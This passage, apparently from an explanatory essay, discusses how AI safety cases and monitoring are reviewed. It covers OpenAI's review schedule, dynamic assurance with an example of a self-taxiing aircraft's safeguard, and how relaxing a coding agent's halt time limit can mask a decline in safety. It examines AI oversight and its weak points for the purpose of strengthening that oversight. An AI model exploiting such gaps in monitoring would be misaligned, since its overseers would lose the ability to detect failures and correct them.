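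Scheduled reviews are slower. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and assesses its whole framework at least every 12 months. It may also act sooner after further training, a riskier use or integration, or a serious incident. These triggers cover new models and many new permissions, but the framework doesn't list a missed drill or a run of monitoring failures. A company's monitor could fail every week without a serious incident, and the company would have no stated reason to review its report before the six months were up.

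Some researchers propose continuously updating the safety case with operating data, an approach called dynamic assurance. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that steers itself on the ground using machine learning, with a safeguard that disengages the system when it strays too far. In the example, at least eight successful disengagements in ten taxi operations would confirm that the safeguard performs as intended. That is a small sample, since a safeguard with a 30% failure rate would still pass 38% of the time.

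The example also shows how a safety record can hide a gradual decline. The operators relax the safeguard so that it acts only after a larger deviation. The aircraft's official risk level stays the same, but a more sensitive measure shows the risk rising, and further data eventually put the risk above the target, although no harm has occurred. The analysts can see the decline only because they keep counting failures against the original limit. If the company with the coding agent relaxed its time limit for a halt from five minutes to eight, it should still count every halt that took longer than five.
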